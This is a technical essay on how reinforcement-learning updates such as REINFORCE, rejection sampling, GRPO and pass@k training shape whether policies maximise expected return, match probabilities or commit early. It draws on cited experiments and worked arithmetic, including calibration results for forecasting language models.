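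The disagreement depends on large swings. If the risky action yielded 1.07 or 0.95, its geometric mean would be 1.008, and both processes would favour it.

In practice, the basic loop can nearly stop choosing an action. When f is 0.001, the factor f(1 − f) is about 250 times smaller than when f is one half, so an action that has become rare becomes common again very slowly, even if it is now the better one. Davis and Recht make a related point that fine-tuning a language model on correct answers cannot make progress on a question if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a correct answer to it. But the action becomes rare through many small updates that follow its average score, and a single unlucky round does not eliminate it.

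### An experiment with shared states

Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in an environment where each round has one state shared by all copies. A network chooses between a task action, which completes an assignment, and a conduct action, which obeys a rule. Its inputs are two numbers that describe how much is at stake for the task and for the rule. In 84 of the 144 combinations of stakes, the environment sometimes rewards the task and sometimes conduct, in proportions that depend on the stakes. In the other 60, it never rewards the task.

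Some networks trained with REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 when the sampled action matched the state. The others, called state networks, learned to predict which action the state would reward, and then took each action with the predicted probability. The researchers also varied how much past data the networks replayed. After every round, a network took four gradient steps, each on a batch of 64 draws. Without replay, all 64 draws were copies of the newest observation. With full replay, they came from the network's entire history. The REINFORCE networks chose new actions for the replayed states, so their updates still reflected the current policy.

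The next table shows each network's growth regret after 20,000 rounds, averaged over five random seeds. Growth regret is the logarithmic growth per round that a lineage would lose by following the network's policy instead of matching the reward frequencies.

| Training target | Newest observation only | Full replay |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the rewarded action | 0.13 | 0.0011 |
| Earn reward (REINFORCE) | 1.3, still rising | 1.1, still rising |

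The REINFORCE networks approached a policy of always taking the more likely action in each situation. A regret of 1.1 means a lineage following such a policy would shrink to about a third of the matching lineage's size in one round, and the regret grows without limit as the policy nears certainty. The state network with full replay matched the reward frequencies closely. Its regret was lower than the 0.0048 of a rule that counts past rewards in each situation. Without replay, the state network kept moving towards the most recent state, and more experience did not reduce its regret.

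The gradients for a single 80/20 situation explain the difference. Training a state network adds 1 − f to the log-odds of the first action when the state rewards that action and subtracts f when it rewards the second, whatever action the network would have taken. The average change is 0.8(1 − f) − 0.2f = 0.8 − f, which is zero at f = 0.8. Under REINFORCE, only episodes in which the network took the rewarded action contribute, so the average change is 0.6 f(1 − f), which is zero only at certainty. The prediction target, 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f), equals the lineage's growth rate minus the constant log m, so a state network optimises the same quantity that natural selection favours.

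The REINFORCE result without replay is the most relevant to the claim about shared luck, because every batch had a single state and the policy still moved towards the more likely action. It also qualifies the comparison Brennan and colleagues draw between their model and training loops that carry rewarded instances forward. That comparison holds for loops that keep some policies and discard others. A REINFORCE network also learns from its rewarded actions, but the rewarded and unrewarded instances share one set of parameters, so dropping an instance does not drop a policy. Brennan and colleagues also acknowledge that maximising a learned reward need not produce matching.

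A second phase tested whether the learned behaviour would last. The networks spent 3,000 more rounds in an environment that always rewarded the task. In the 60 situations where it had learned to take the conduct action, the REINFORCE network without replay switched completely to the task within about 10 more encounters per situation. The network with full replay kept taking the conduct action almost every time. By then, its record for each situation held about 139 rounds that rewarded conduct and 21 that rewarded the task, so its behaviour agreed with the average over that record.

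The networks behaved less predictably outside their training range. When the task stakes were twice the largest value in training, in situations where the rule should still have applied, the REINFORCE networks took the task action with probability 0.83 without replay and 0.69 with it. Training had not selected for these mixtures, since no training episode came from such situations. They result from how the networks extrapolate, but an evaluator might easily mistake them for hedging.

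These networks have two hidden layers of 32 units and make one decision per episode. Growth regret was calculated from the networks' choice probabilities, so no lineages competed. The result about the average update holds for a network of any size because it follows from the algebra. But size and complexity affect whether training reaches the policy with the highest expected return, and what the policy does in unfamiliar situations. Brennan and colleagues propose a test on an open-weight language model but report no results from one.

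### Objectives that depart from expected return by design

Designers can also give the loop a different objective, whose gradient the parameters will then follow. Training from human feedback commonly does this in a mild form. The designer rewards the model for answers that people would rate highly and penalises it for moving away from a reference policy. According to Brennan and colleagues, when there are two actions, the optimal odds of the first equal its odds under the reference policy multiplied by e^(γd), where d is the difference in reward and γ is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. If the reference policy takes each action half the time and the average rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, the optimum takes the first action 65 percent of the time at γ = 1 and 99.8 percent at γ = 10. This mixture scores higher on the penalised objective than either action alone. The proportions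 would be the same with separate or shared luck, so a mixture in a model trained this way is no evidence of hedging.

More deliberate departures come from economics. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed cumulative prospect theory to describe how people choose under risk. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and replaces probabilities with weights, which typically exaggerate rare events. In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2024) derive an update for this objective by replacing the return R in the REINFORCE update with a function φ(R). For an ordinary utility function u, φ(R) is u(R). With probability weights, φ(R) also depends on how likely the current policy is to exceed each level of return, so the algorithm runs a second set of episodes and sorts their returns to estimate those probabilities.

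The proof that the estimate approaches the true gradient also assumes that the episodes in this second set are independent. If every episode shared one coin toss, a policy that always took a gamble would get the same return every time, and the algorithm would treat the gamble as a certain payoff.

Lepel and Barakat tested the method on a choice between a sure gain of 2 and an even chance of 5 or nothing. Plain policy-gradient training learned to take the gamble, which averages 2.5, and prospect-theory training learned to take the sure gain. When they turned the gains into losses, plain training took the sure loss of 2 and prospect-theory training took the gamble. They write that expected utility cannot reproduce both prospect-theory choices, but a utility function that curves in opposite directions for gains and losses can. With the exponent of 0.6 from their experiment, a sure 2 has utility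 1.52 and the gamble has expected utility 1.31. The order reverses for losses, and neither result needs probability weights. The prospect-theory choices therefore depart from maximizing expected return but do not violate expected utility.

Probability weights can produce a real violation. Lepel and Barakat prove that the best policy under prospect theory may have to be random, whereas with a utility function alone, a deterministic policy that can depend on past events is always enough. In a small example, the weight for a probability p is 2p − p², and the choice is between a sure return of 1 and a 10 percent chance of 5. The objective multiplies the first unit of return by the weight for receiving anything, and the other four units by the weight for receiving 5. The sure return is worth 1 and the gamble 0.95. A policy that tosses a fair coin between them receives something with probability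 0.55 and 5 with probability 0.05, so it is worth 0.80 + 4 × 0.0975, or about 1.19. Training on this objective would move the policy towards a mixture that no expected-utility maximiser strictly prefers to both options, even if random outcomes were independent across episodes.

Tail-risk measures violate independence without favouring mixtures. Conditional value at risk, a common one, is the average return over the worst outcomes, such as the worst half. Measured over the worst half, a sure 4 is better than a fair coin toss for 3 or 10, which scores 3. If each option has a 50 percent chance of being replaced by a prize of 100, the worst half is everything except that prize, so the coin toss is better, averaging 6.5 against 4. Lepel and Barakat list this measure as a special case of prospect theory, but its weights change too abruptly for their theorem to cover it.

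A designer may also care only about which of two policies tends to beat the other. Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues develop an algorithm for such comparisons in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*. These comparisons can violate independence and even form cycles. In their example, two players each choose one of three unusual dice, and the higher roll wins. Die A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The best policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13. Every die averages 3.5, so expected return ranks all mixtures equally.

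For games of this kind, Gilbert and colleagues adapt a method that repeatedly finds the best reply to the record of all past choices. Each reply solves an ordinary expected-return problem and can be a single fixed policy. The mixture arises over many episodes because each choice changes the record, and so changes which die earns the highest reward next.

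## Early commitment and luck that lasts a whole run

Starting from given parameters, a linear update follows expected return on average. But a run is a single sequence of updates, and it can miss the policy with the highest expected return in two ways. First, the current policy determines which actions the run tries, so after early bad luck with an action, the run may stop trying it and miss the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Second, some luck, such as an error in the reward model, stays the same throughout the run, so longer training doesn't average it out.

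### When the learner chooses its own data

Suppose a learner tries each of two actions once, then always takes the one with the better average so far. The sure action always pays 1. The risky action pays 2.2 or 0 with equal chance, which averages 1.1. In half of all runs, the risky action pays 0 on its first try, so the learner never takes it again and its average stays at 0. In the other half, it pays 2.2 first, but later zeros can still pull its average below 1. About 87 percent of runs end up taking the sure action forever, although it has the lower expected return.

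Good luck doesn't do the same damage, because a learner that overrates an action keeps taking it and discovers the mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, by Fujikawa, recounts the source of the name, a cat that jumps on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids even cold ones. Denrell and March argue that any process that repeats successful actions, including competitive selection, is biased against risky and novel options. Slower or less precise adaptation weakens the bias, but it also keeps the learner longer on options that really are poor.

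*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) proves that the bias remains even if the learner samples a worse-looking action less often instead of dropping it completely. For example, suppose a learner tries the risky action nine more times if the first try yields 2.2, but only once more if it yields 0. The learner's final estimate averages 1.21 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. The average across all learners is 0.88, although the action is worth 1.1.

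Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, analysed epsilon-greedy, a widely used algorithm that usually takes the action with the best average so far but, with a small probability epsilon, picks an action at random. In their main result, epsilon shrinks towards zero slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring. If one action always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, the probability that the algorithm takes the safe action approaches one. While the risky action's total reward is positive, the algorithm takes it almost every round, so the total changes quickly. Once the total is negative, it changes only when the algorithm picks the risky action at random, so it stays negative most of the time.

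This strong preference does not reduce expected return, because the two actions have equal averages. When the risky action has the higher average, epsilon-greedy eventually learns to take it, but the bias can last a long time. Haupt and Narayanan found a long-lasting bias in simulations with a safe payoff of 0 and a risky payoff spread evenly between −1 and 1.2.

They also tested corrections. Giving more weight to payoffs from actions that the algorithm was unlikely to choose made it risk-neutral when it had two actions and explored enough, but not when it had three actions. A stronger weighting that removes the bias from the estimates made the algorithm prefer risk. A large enough bonus for actions with little data worked for any number of actions.

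### Policy gradients that settle on a worse action

Chung, Thomas and colleagues showed in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) that a policy gradient can make a similar mistake even when rewards aren't random. They studied the natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that cancels the factor f(1 − f), so updates stay large even when the policy is nearly certain. They also subtracted a *baseline* of −1 from every return, which leaves the average update unchanged. One action always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. At three increasing step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs settled on the action with reward 0.

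The arithmetic shows how this can happen although the average update is correct. Let p be the probability of the better action and α the step size. Subtracting −1 turns the rewards into 2 and 1, so taking either action makes it more likely. Taking the better action adds 2α/p to its log-odds, and taking the worse one subtracts α/(1 − p). The average change is

p × 2α/p − (1 − p) × α/(1 − p) = α,

which is positive at every p. But at p = 0.001, this average combines a jump of 2,000α in one update out of a thousand with a small step in the wrong direction in all the others. Each wrong step also makes the jump less likely. With α = 0.1, a run that reaches p = 0.001 has only about a 1 percent chance of ever taking the better action again. A few enormous jumps keep the average correct, just as a few lucky histories give the lineage that always takes the first action its large expected size.

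Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, extended this result to any number of actions. With fixed positive rewards and no baseline, both the natural policy gradient and a version that rescales every update to the same length have some chance of settling on any action, including the worst. They also proved a tradeoff between speed and reliability for a broad class of algorithms that have no outside information about which action is best. If such an algorithm's error shrinks faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates, it has some chance of converging to the wrong action.

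Ordinary REINFORCE is on the reliable side of this trade-off. Its updates shrink as the policy becomes certain, so even if the policy takes only the worse action, the probability of the better one falls no faster than about 1/t after t updates. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the policy will eventually try the better action again. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that the ordinary gradient reaches the best action with constant step sizes, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to arbitrarily large constant step sizes. The later proof allows random rewards but assumes a single decision in which no two actions have the same average reward.

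However, these guarantees apply only in the limit, and a real run can stop long before then. In the 80/20 case, suppose REINFORCE updates after every episode with a step size of 10, starting from f = 0.5. If the first episode takes the second action and earns a reward, f drops to 0.007. At that value, the policy would take the first action and earn a reward only about once in 190 episodes, and each reward for the second action lowers f further. Chung and colleagues also found that ordinary policy gradients could stay near a worse action when the baseline was negative, despite their proof of eventual convergence.

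### Which remedies work

The most direct remedy is to keep trying every action. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural policy gradient reaches the best action, even with random rewards, if a separate sampling policy chooses the actions and gives each one enough probability. The algorithm must then reweight the returns to correct for the difference between the two policies. The state networks in the experiment by Brennan and colleagues avoided the problem more simply because they received, in every round, the action that the environment would have rewarded, so their choices did not limit what they could learn.

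A higher baseline also helps. In a case with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues showed that the baseline with the least noise could let the policy commit to the action worth 0.7. With a noisier baseline between 0.7 and 1, the policy was guaranteed to settle on the best action, because every update made that action more likely. Designers don't know these rewards in advance, but they can use an estimate of the current policy's average return as the baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this is enough for the natural policy gradient to reach the best action when rewards are fixed. The paper suggests that such baselines may help more by slowing commitment than by reducing noise.

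Another common method adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. The bonus can prevent early commitment, but Chung and colleagues note that it also keeps the policy from settling fully on the best action.

Mei and colleagues recommend running the fast algorithm several times and keeping the best result. If each run independently has a 22 percent chance of failing, three runs will all fail only about 1 percent of the time. This adds selection among finished runs, and it works only if the developer can tell which run is best.

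### Evidence from language models

Mei and colleagues also suggest that their theory explains why practical algorithms often give very different results when run with different random seeds. Two of the most popular, TRPO and PPO, build on the natural policy gradient. But the theorems about failure apply to fixed rewards and exact versions of the update, so they do not show how often a large language model commits too early.

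*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from small language models trained on text puzzles. A familiar tool normally removes an obstacle 80 percent of the time. Occasionally the rule has changed, so the familiar tool never works and another one does. If the rule changes 5 percent of the time, the probability that it has changed is 21 percent after the familiar tool fails once and 57 percent after it fails twice. Switching tools becomes the better choice when this probability reaches about 44 percent, so the model should switch after the second failure.

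The researchers first trained the models on games by a scripted player that switched with these probabilities. By imitating the player, the models learned a form of probability matching, switching 22 percent of the time after one failure and 56 percent after two. Reinforcement learning then lowered the first figure to 10 percent and raised the second to 77 percent. The models thus became more consistent in staying after one failure and switching after two, as expected from an objective that maximizes expected return.

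The result was different when the training games rarely showed a switch at the right time. Of 210 reinforcement learning runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for some. With the same settings, one run could learn it for all nine rules and another for none. Where the games showed the switch in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, all 90 runs failed to learn it, and training cut the already small probability the models gave it by between a quarter and a half.

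The training algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem, and it can reinforce switching only if at least one attempt in the group switches and succeeds. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the expected number of such groups before training and could use it to predict a run's chance of learning the switch. The chance was about 50% with 35 expected groups and about 90% with 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned with the original amount.

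These runs resemble the hot stove effect, since a policy that rarely tries an action gets little evidence that the action is good. But the action was rare because of the earlier training data, not because its first few tries had earned low rewards. The models had between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, far fewer than commercial language models, so the experiment does not confirm that large models commit early. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that language models making repeated choices turn small accidental asymmetries into stable preferences. That finding concerns how models behave in use, and reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

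### Luck drawn once per run

The second problem arises even if the learner tries every action as often as it should. Many runs take their rewards from a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate an output. Developers usually train it on a limited sample of human judgments, and a different sample would have produced somewhat different scores. If a run uses one reward model throughout, the luck of that sample affects the whole run. The same kind of luck affects a run with a single grader or a single version of a simulated environment.

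Suppose a randomly drawn reward model favours the first action with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. If every batch uses a new reward model, a policy trained with small steps learns to take the first action, as in the basic training loop. If one reward model lasts for the whole run, every update pushes the policy towards the same action. In about 80 percent of runs the policy learns always to take the first action, and in the other 20 percent it learns never to take it.

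Each of these runs has correctly maximised expected return given its own reward model, and no single policy mixes. Averaged over all the runs, though, the first action appears 80 percent of the time, as in probability matching. The linearity argument fails across runs because it requires the luck in each episode to have the right distribution given the current parameters. Here, a low f is a sign that the run's reward model favours the second action, and the same reward model will also score the next batch.

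The split also ignores how much better one action scores than the other. Suppose four out of five reward models give the first action a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, while the fifth gives them 0 and 10. The second action has the higher average score, 2 against 0.8, so a run with a new reward model for every batch would learn to take it. With one reward model per run, 80 percent of runs still learn the first action, because each run depends only on which action its own reward model scores higher. Unlike the best share for a growing lineage, the split also doesn't depend on survival rates.

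The harm from a random draw that stays fixed for a whole training run depends on whether the same draw applies after training. If the draw is a version of the environment and the policy will be used in that version, training on it helps, because every run learns the right action. If each use brings a new draw with the same 80/20 odds, a randomly chosen run succeeds only 68 percent of the time, the same rate as a policy that chooses between the two actions at 80/20 odds. If the first action is always better but the reward model for each run has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, one run in five learns the wrong behaviour completely.

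Running more episodes or more random seeds does not help while the reward model stays the same, because every run learns from the same error. Averaging the scores of several reward models helps. With five independent reward models that each give 1 to the action they favour and 0 to the other, the average favours the first action about 94 percent of the time. Averaging helps less if the reward models share errors because they learned from the same human judgments. Replacing the reward model during a run also helps, but only before the policy has almost stopped taking one of the actions.

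None of the experiments described above varied the reward model between runs, so the 80/20 split is still only an arithmetic prediction. Early commitment can also divide runs between two actions. To tell the two causes apart, a developer could repeat the training with the same reward model and new random seeds. If the runs still settle on different actions, variation in the reward model cannot be the whole explanation.

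### Whether these runs violate expected utility

A policy that always takes a sure 1 over an even chance of 2.2 or 0 does not violate expected utility, because an agent whose utility is the square root of its return would make the same choice. This does not show that training gave the policy such a utility function, since a different distribution of payoffs can reverse the apparent attitude to risk. If the risky action pays 1.1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, it averages 0.99, less than the sure 1. Yet after one try of each action, 90 percent of learners prefer the risky one. They would look risk-seeking until enough zeros had lowered its observed average.

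The choices of such learners across several tasks can violate expected utility. With the three dice in Gilbert and colleagues' example, a learner that rolls two dice once each and keeps the die that lands higher will most often choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function fits that cycle. A single network that learned all three choices from so little data could easily make these cyclic choices, and it would then be a non-expected-utility policy by the definition used here.

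However, the violation comes from estimation error, and nothing in this process rewards it. All three dice have the same average, so more rolls before the learner commits would remove its systematic preference. More rounds have the opposite effect on hedging against shared luck, because they make the advantage of a lineage that matches more certain.

A fixed draw does not favour violations either. Each run always takes the action its reward model scores highest, as an expected-utility maximiser with those rewards would. The 80/20 split is across separately trained policies, and it affects growth only if someone deploys many of them together. Copies of a single run all take the same action, so a shared draw that goes against that action harms them all.

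## Scoring answers in groups

REINFORCE stays linear even when chance affects a whole batch at once, but many language models now learn from a different kind of update. The training program samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and weights each answer by how its score compares with the rest of its group. The best-known such method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that GRPO became popular after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025. Its practical appeal is that it uses the group's average score instead of a second neural network, which older methods train only to predict scores.

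The scores are often binary. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the usual checks: a program compares the final answer with a reference answer, runs generated code against tests, or looks for a required format. All the answers in a group face the same check. If the model can work out the reference answer from the prompt, a given answer's score doesn't depend on chance. But the prompt may leave out a necessary fact, the reference may be wrong, or the question may concern a random event. The reference is then a single random draw shared by the whole group, although other prompts in the batch have their own draws.

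This sharing affects noise, as in the basic training loop. Gong and colleagues show that if the total number of answers is fixed, larger groups make the group average more accurate but allow fewer prompts, so the variation between prompts averages out less well. More importantly, the sharing affects the objective, because the weight of each answer now depends on the scores of the others in its group.

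### What the weights do to the objective

Let p be the model's chance of answering a given prompt correctly. Davis and Recht prove that, with binary scores, a broad family of these methods follows on average the gradient of

the average over prompts of h(p),

where h is an increasing function that depends on how the method weights the answers. For REINFORCE, h(p) = p.

Rejection sampling is the easiest other case to derive. The program samples M answers to a prompt, discards the wrong ones, and moves the parameters along the average of ∇log π(y) over the correct ones, where π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y. If every answer is wrong, it skips the prompt. Among correct answers, a particular answer y turns up with probability π(y)/p. The expected value of ∇log π(y) for a correct answer is therefore

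Σ (π(y)/p) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y)/p = ∇p/p,

where the sums run over the correct answers. Averaging several correct answers does not change this expectation. At least one of the M answers is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M, so the expected update is

[(1 − (1 − p)^M)/p] ∇p.

The factor in square brackets is the slope of h. With M = 1 it equals 1, which gives REINFORCE. As M grows, it approaches 1/p, the slope of log p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that REINFORCE and rejection sampling differ only slightly in code. REINFORCE divides a sum by the total number of answers, while rejection sampling divides the same sum by the number of correct ones. Taking more samples per prompt reduces noise in both methods, but in rejection sampling it also changes the objective.

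GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't change the direction of the expected update as long as each answer's score depends only on that answer. Gong and colleagues note that the expected update is exactly the gradient of the expected score if the mean covers only the other answers in a group of G, and (G − 1)/G times that gradient if the mean also includes the answer's own score.

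The division does change the objective. In an idealised version that uses the true mean and standard deviation instead of the group's, the divisor is √(p(1 − p)), so the slope of h is 1/√(p(1 − p)) and h(p) is twice the arcsine of √p. Mroueh gives the resulting weights as √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. If one answer in ten is correct, a correct answer has weight 3 and a wrong one −1/3. If nine in ten are correct, a correct answer has weight 1/3 and a wrong one −3.

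### Prompts the model cannot tell apart

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between two kinds of prompt. Answer A is correct for 80 percent of them and answer B for the other 20 percent. Davis and Recht do not discuss this case, so what follows is a calculation from their formula and not an experimental result. If the model gives answer A with probability f, its chance of being correct is f on the first kind of prompt and 1 − f on the second. Training therefore climbs

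0.8 h(f) + 0.2 h(1 − f).

With h(p) = p, this is highest at f = 1. With h(p) = log p, it equals the lineage's growth rate in the 80/20 case, apart from a constant, and is highest at f = 0.8. So rejection sampling with very many answers per prompt favours probability matching, as natural selection does under shared draws.

The table gives the slope of h at three levels of success. This slope determines how much a prompt counts. The last column gives the share of A answers that maximises each objective.

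| Method | Slope at p = 1% | Slope at p = 50% | Slope at p = 99% | Best share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Rejection sampling, 4 answers | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Rejection sampling, 8 answers | 7.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Rejection sampling, limit (log p) | 100 | 2 | 1.0 | 80% |
| GRPO, idealised | 10 | 2 | 10 | 100% |
| At least one success in 2 tries | 2.0 | 1 | 0.02 | 80% |
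| At least one success in 4 tries | 3.9 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 61% |

Rejection sampling favours a mix of A and B only if the groups are large enough. When the model almost always answers A, an occasional B is the only correct answer in its group if the reference is B. Rejection sampling then gives it the full weight of the update, M times what REINFORCE would give it. On the other prompts, the A answers share the weight among all M. Mixing in some B therefore raises the objective once 0.2 × M exceeds 0.8, which happens above four answers per group. With 16 answers, the best share of A is already 80.5 percent. At that group size, mixing is best only if the less common answer is correct for more than one prompt in 17. If 1 percent of the references are wrong, always giving the usual answer is still best under rejection sampling.

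If each answer in a group had its own independently drawn reference, it would succeed with probability 0.8f + 0.2(1 − f), and any increasing function of that probability is highest at f = 1. Here, as in evolution, the mixture requires both a shared draw and a curved objective.

GRPO's curve has a different shape, with the same slope at p as at 1 − p. With two possible answers it does not lead to mixing, because the more common kind of prompt always outweighs the other. With three possible answers, correct in 40, 30 and 30 percent of cases, the idealised objective is highest when the model gives them 80, 10 and 10 percent of the time. This lowers the chance of a correct answer from 40 to 38 percent. However, the idealised form assumes very large groups. Davis and Recht also give the exact weights for finite groups, and under these weights always giving the first answer is best when each group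 has 16 answers. No mixture is even a local optimum until a group has about 60 answers.

The last two rows of the table concern *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. For a single prompt it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Developers often report pass@k for mathematics and programming, where a program can pick out the correct attempt, and some also train for it. In the 80/20 example, the odds of A over B that maximize pass@k are 4^(1/(k − 1)). The best policy therefore answers A 80 percent of the time at k = 2 and 61 percent at k = 4, and it approaches an even split as k grows.

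Training for pass@k favours giving the rarer answer some of the time, however seldom it is correct. If B is correct for only 1 percent of the prompts, training for pass@8 favours giving A just 66 percent of the time. Compared with always giving A, this raises pass@8 from 99 to about 99.9 percent, but if the developer then deployed the model to give one answer, its accuracy would be about 66 percent instead of 99.

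These mixtures violate expected utility if the return is the score of a single answer, for the same reason as probability matching by a single agent. But if one episode consists of two tries and the return is 1 when either succeeds, the mixture has the higher expected return, 84 percent against 80. Similarly, a model trained with rejection sampling violates expected utility if it is judged on a single answer, but behaves like an expected-return maximiser in a game with several tries. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that the rejection sampling gradient with M answers is the sum of the pass@k gradients for k from 1 to M, each divided by k. Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient of expected return in a game where the number of tries is random and k tries have probability proportional to 1/k.

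Davis and Recht note, however, that if the model can represent any policy and training finds the global optimum, every increasing h leads the model to put all probability on correct answers. In the 80/20 example no policy can do this, because the same answer is right for one kind of prompt and wrong for the other. If the model learned to tell them apart, for instance because someone added the missing fact to the prompt, the mixture would lose its advantage. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other h to h(p) = p, and expect the best choice to vary by task.

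### Forecasts scored against one outcome

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested group scoring on models that forecast the probability of yes-or-no events. Each forecast was scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The expected score is highest when the forecast equals the true probability. Each question had one recorded outcome, so the scores in a group all depended on the same random draw.

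In a synthetic test with 20 categories of question, GRPO learned to forecast 1 percent, the lowest probability available, whenever the true probability was below one half, and 99 percent, the highest, whenever it was above. The calibration error, the average gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, was 0.239. Removing the division by the standard deviation reduced it to 0.002. Bereket and Leskovec then trained the language model Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Two other algorithms that omit the division, PPO and RLOO (a leave-one-out version of REINFORCE), also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

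An example shows how the division causes this. Suppose the event has a true probability of 70 percent and the model's forecasts in each group are either 80 or 90 percent. The 90 percent forecast scores 0.12 higher when the event happens and 0.69 lower when it doesn't, so the 80 percent forecast is better on average. But dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size, so only their frequency matters, and the 90 percent forecast scores higher 70 percent of the time. Training therefore moves towards the more extreme forecast. The division has much the same effect as truncation selection, which also ignores the size of the gaps.

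The extreme forecasts do not maximise expected return, but they are compatible with expected utility. An agent would also forecast as close to 0 or 100 percent as it could if its utility were the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is an increasing function of the logarithmic score. The experiment shows that group scoring with a shared draw can select against maximising expected return, but not that it can select for violating expected utility.

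The division does not always produce overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves that with several possible outcomes the division can sharpen the forecast distribution, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes, depending on how widely the scores spread under each outcome. AlphaBet omits the division for this reason. The proof covers a single update to the reported probabilities and does not show how well calibrated a fully trained agent will be.

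Bereket and Leskovec also describe Dr. GRPO, an earlier variant whose designers dropped the division because it weights questions differently according to their difficulty. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, arguing that it adapts the updates to the local curvature of the objective. This argument concerns how well training proceeds, and it is compatible with the finding that the division changes what training optimizes when outcomes are random.

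### What happens to the variety of answers

In training for pass@k, if the program gives every answer in a group the same score for the group's success, subtracting the group's mean makes every score zero. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, avoid this by sampling more than k answers, forming many groups of k from them and comparing the groups. They also derive the resulting weights directly, so the program doesn't have to form the groups.

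Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training left the variety of wrong answers on maze problems unchanged, while pass@k training made the models give more varied answers when they were unsure. On puzzles, the policy's randomness fell to a low level under ordinary training, but under pass@k training it stayed high and rose after about 200 steps. The 80/20 calculation predicts a difference in this direction. But exploration can produce the same pattern, since a model that tries more answers can discover better ones.

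The results for single answers suggest that pass@k training helps through exploration. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved 12.9 percent of a set of puzzles in one try after ordinary training, 17.9 percent after pass@k training, and 30.8 percent after pass@k training followed by ordinary training. If pass@k training had only taught the model to spread its answers over indistinguishable cases, its success rate in one try should have fallen. A model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse in one try after pass@k training (44.5 percent) than after ordinary training (45.2 percent), though its pass@k was higher (57.4 percent against 56.0 percent).

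In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found a clearer trade-off. They trained a small mathematics model for pass@8 in five independent runs and tested it on 500 new problems. Over 500 steps, pass@8 rose from 83.8 to 85.5 percent, while the chance that a single answer was correct fell from 70.1 to 67.7 percent.

They attribute this to prompts sharing parameters. For any one prompt, an update that raises pass@k also raises the chance of a correct single answer, because the two gradients point in the same direction. But pass@k gives more weight to prompts that the model rarely solves, and improving those can make it worse at others. The indistinguishable prompts are the extreme case, since any increase in f raises single-answer accuracy on one kind and lowers it equally on the other. In that example, moving from always A to the pass@2 optimum raises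 pass@2 from 80 to 84 percent and lowers single-answer accuracy from 80 to 68 percent, the same pattern as in the experiment.

Real mathematics problems can be told apart, however, and a larger model or longer training might remove the conflict. Barakat and colleagues also measured the gradients of two larger models on problems sorted by difficulty and found that the gradients from hard problems opposed the average improvement. In one of these models, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones and reversed the direction of the pass@k update. That test left out problems of medium difficulty and used only the final hidden layer's parameters, so it shows that the conflict can occur but gives little evidence of how large it usually is.

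Averaging over correct answers has so far shown less of a trade-off. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares GRPO with MaxRL, a version of the rejection-sampling update that also subtracts the mean. MaxRL with N answers per prompt has the same objective as plain rejection sampling with N − 1. The experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with 16 answers per prompt. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO in single-answer accuracy on all four benchmarks. GRPO reduced coverage when the models had many tries, while MaxRL improved on the original models' pass@k in 7 of 8 comparisons.

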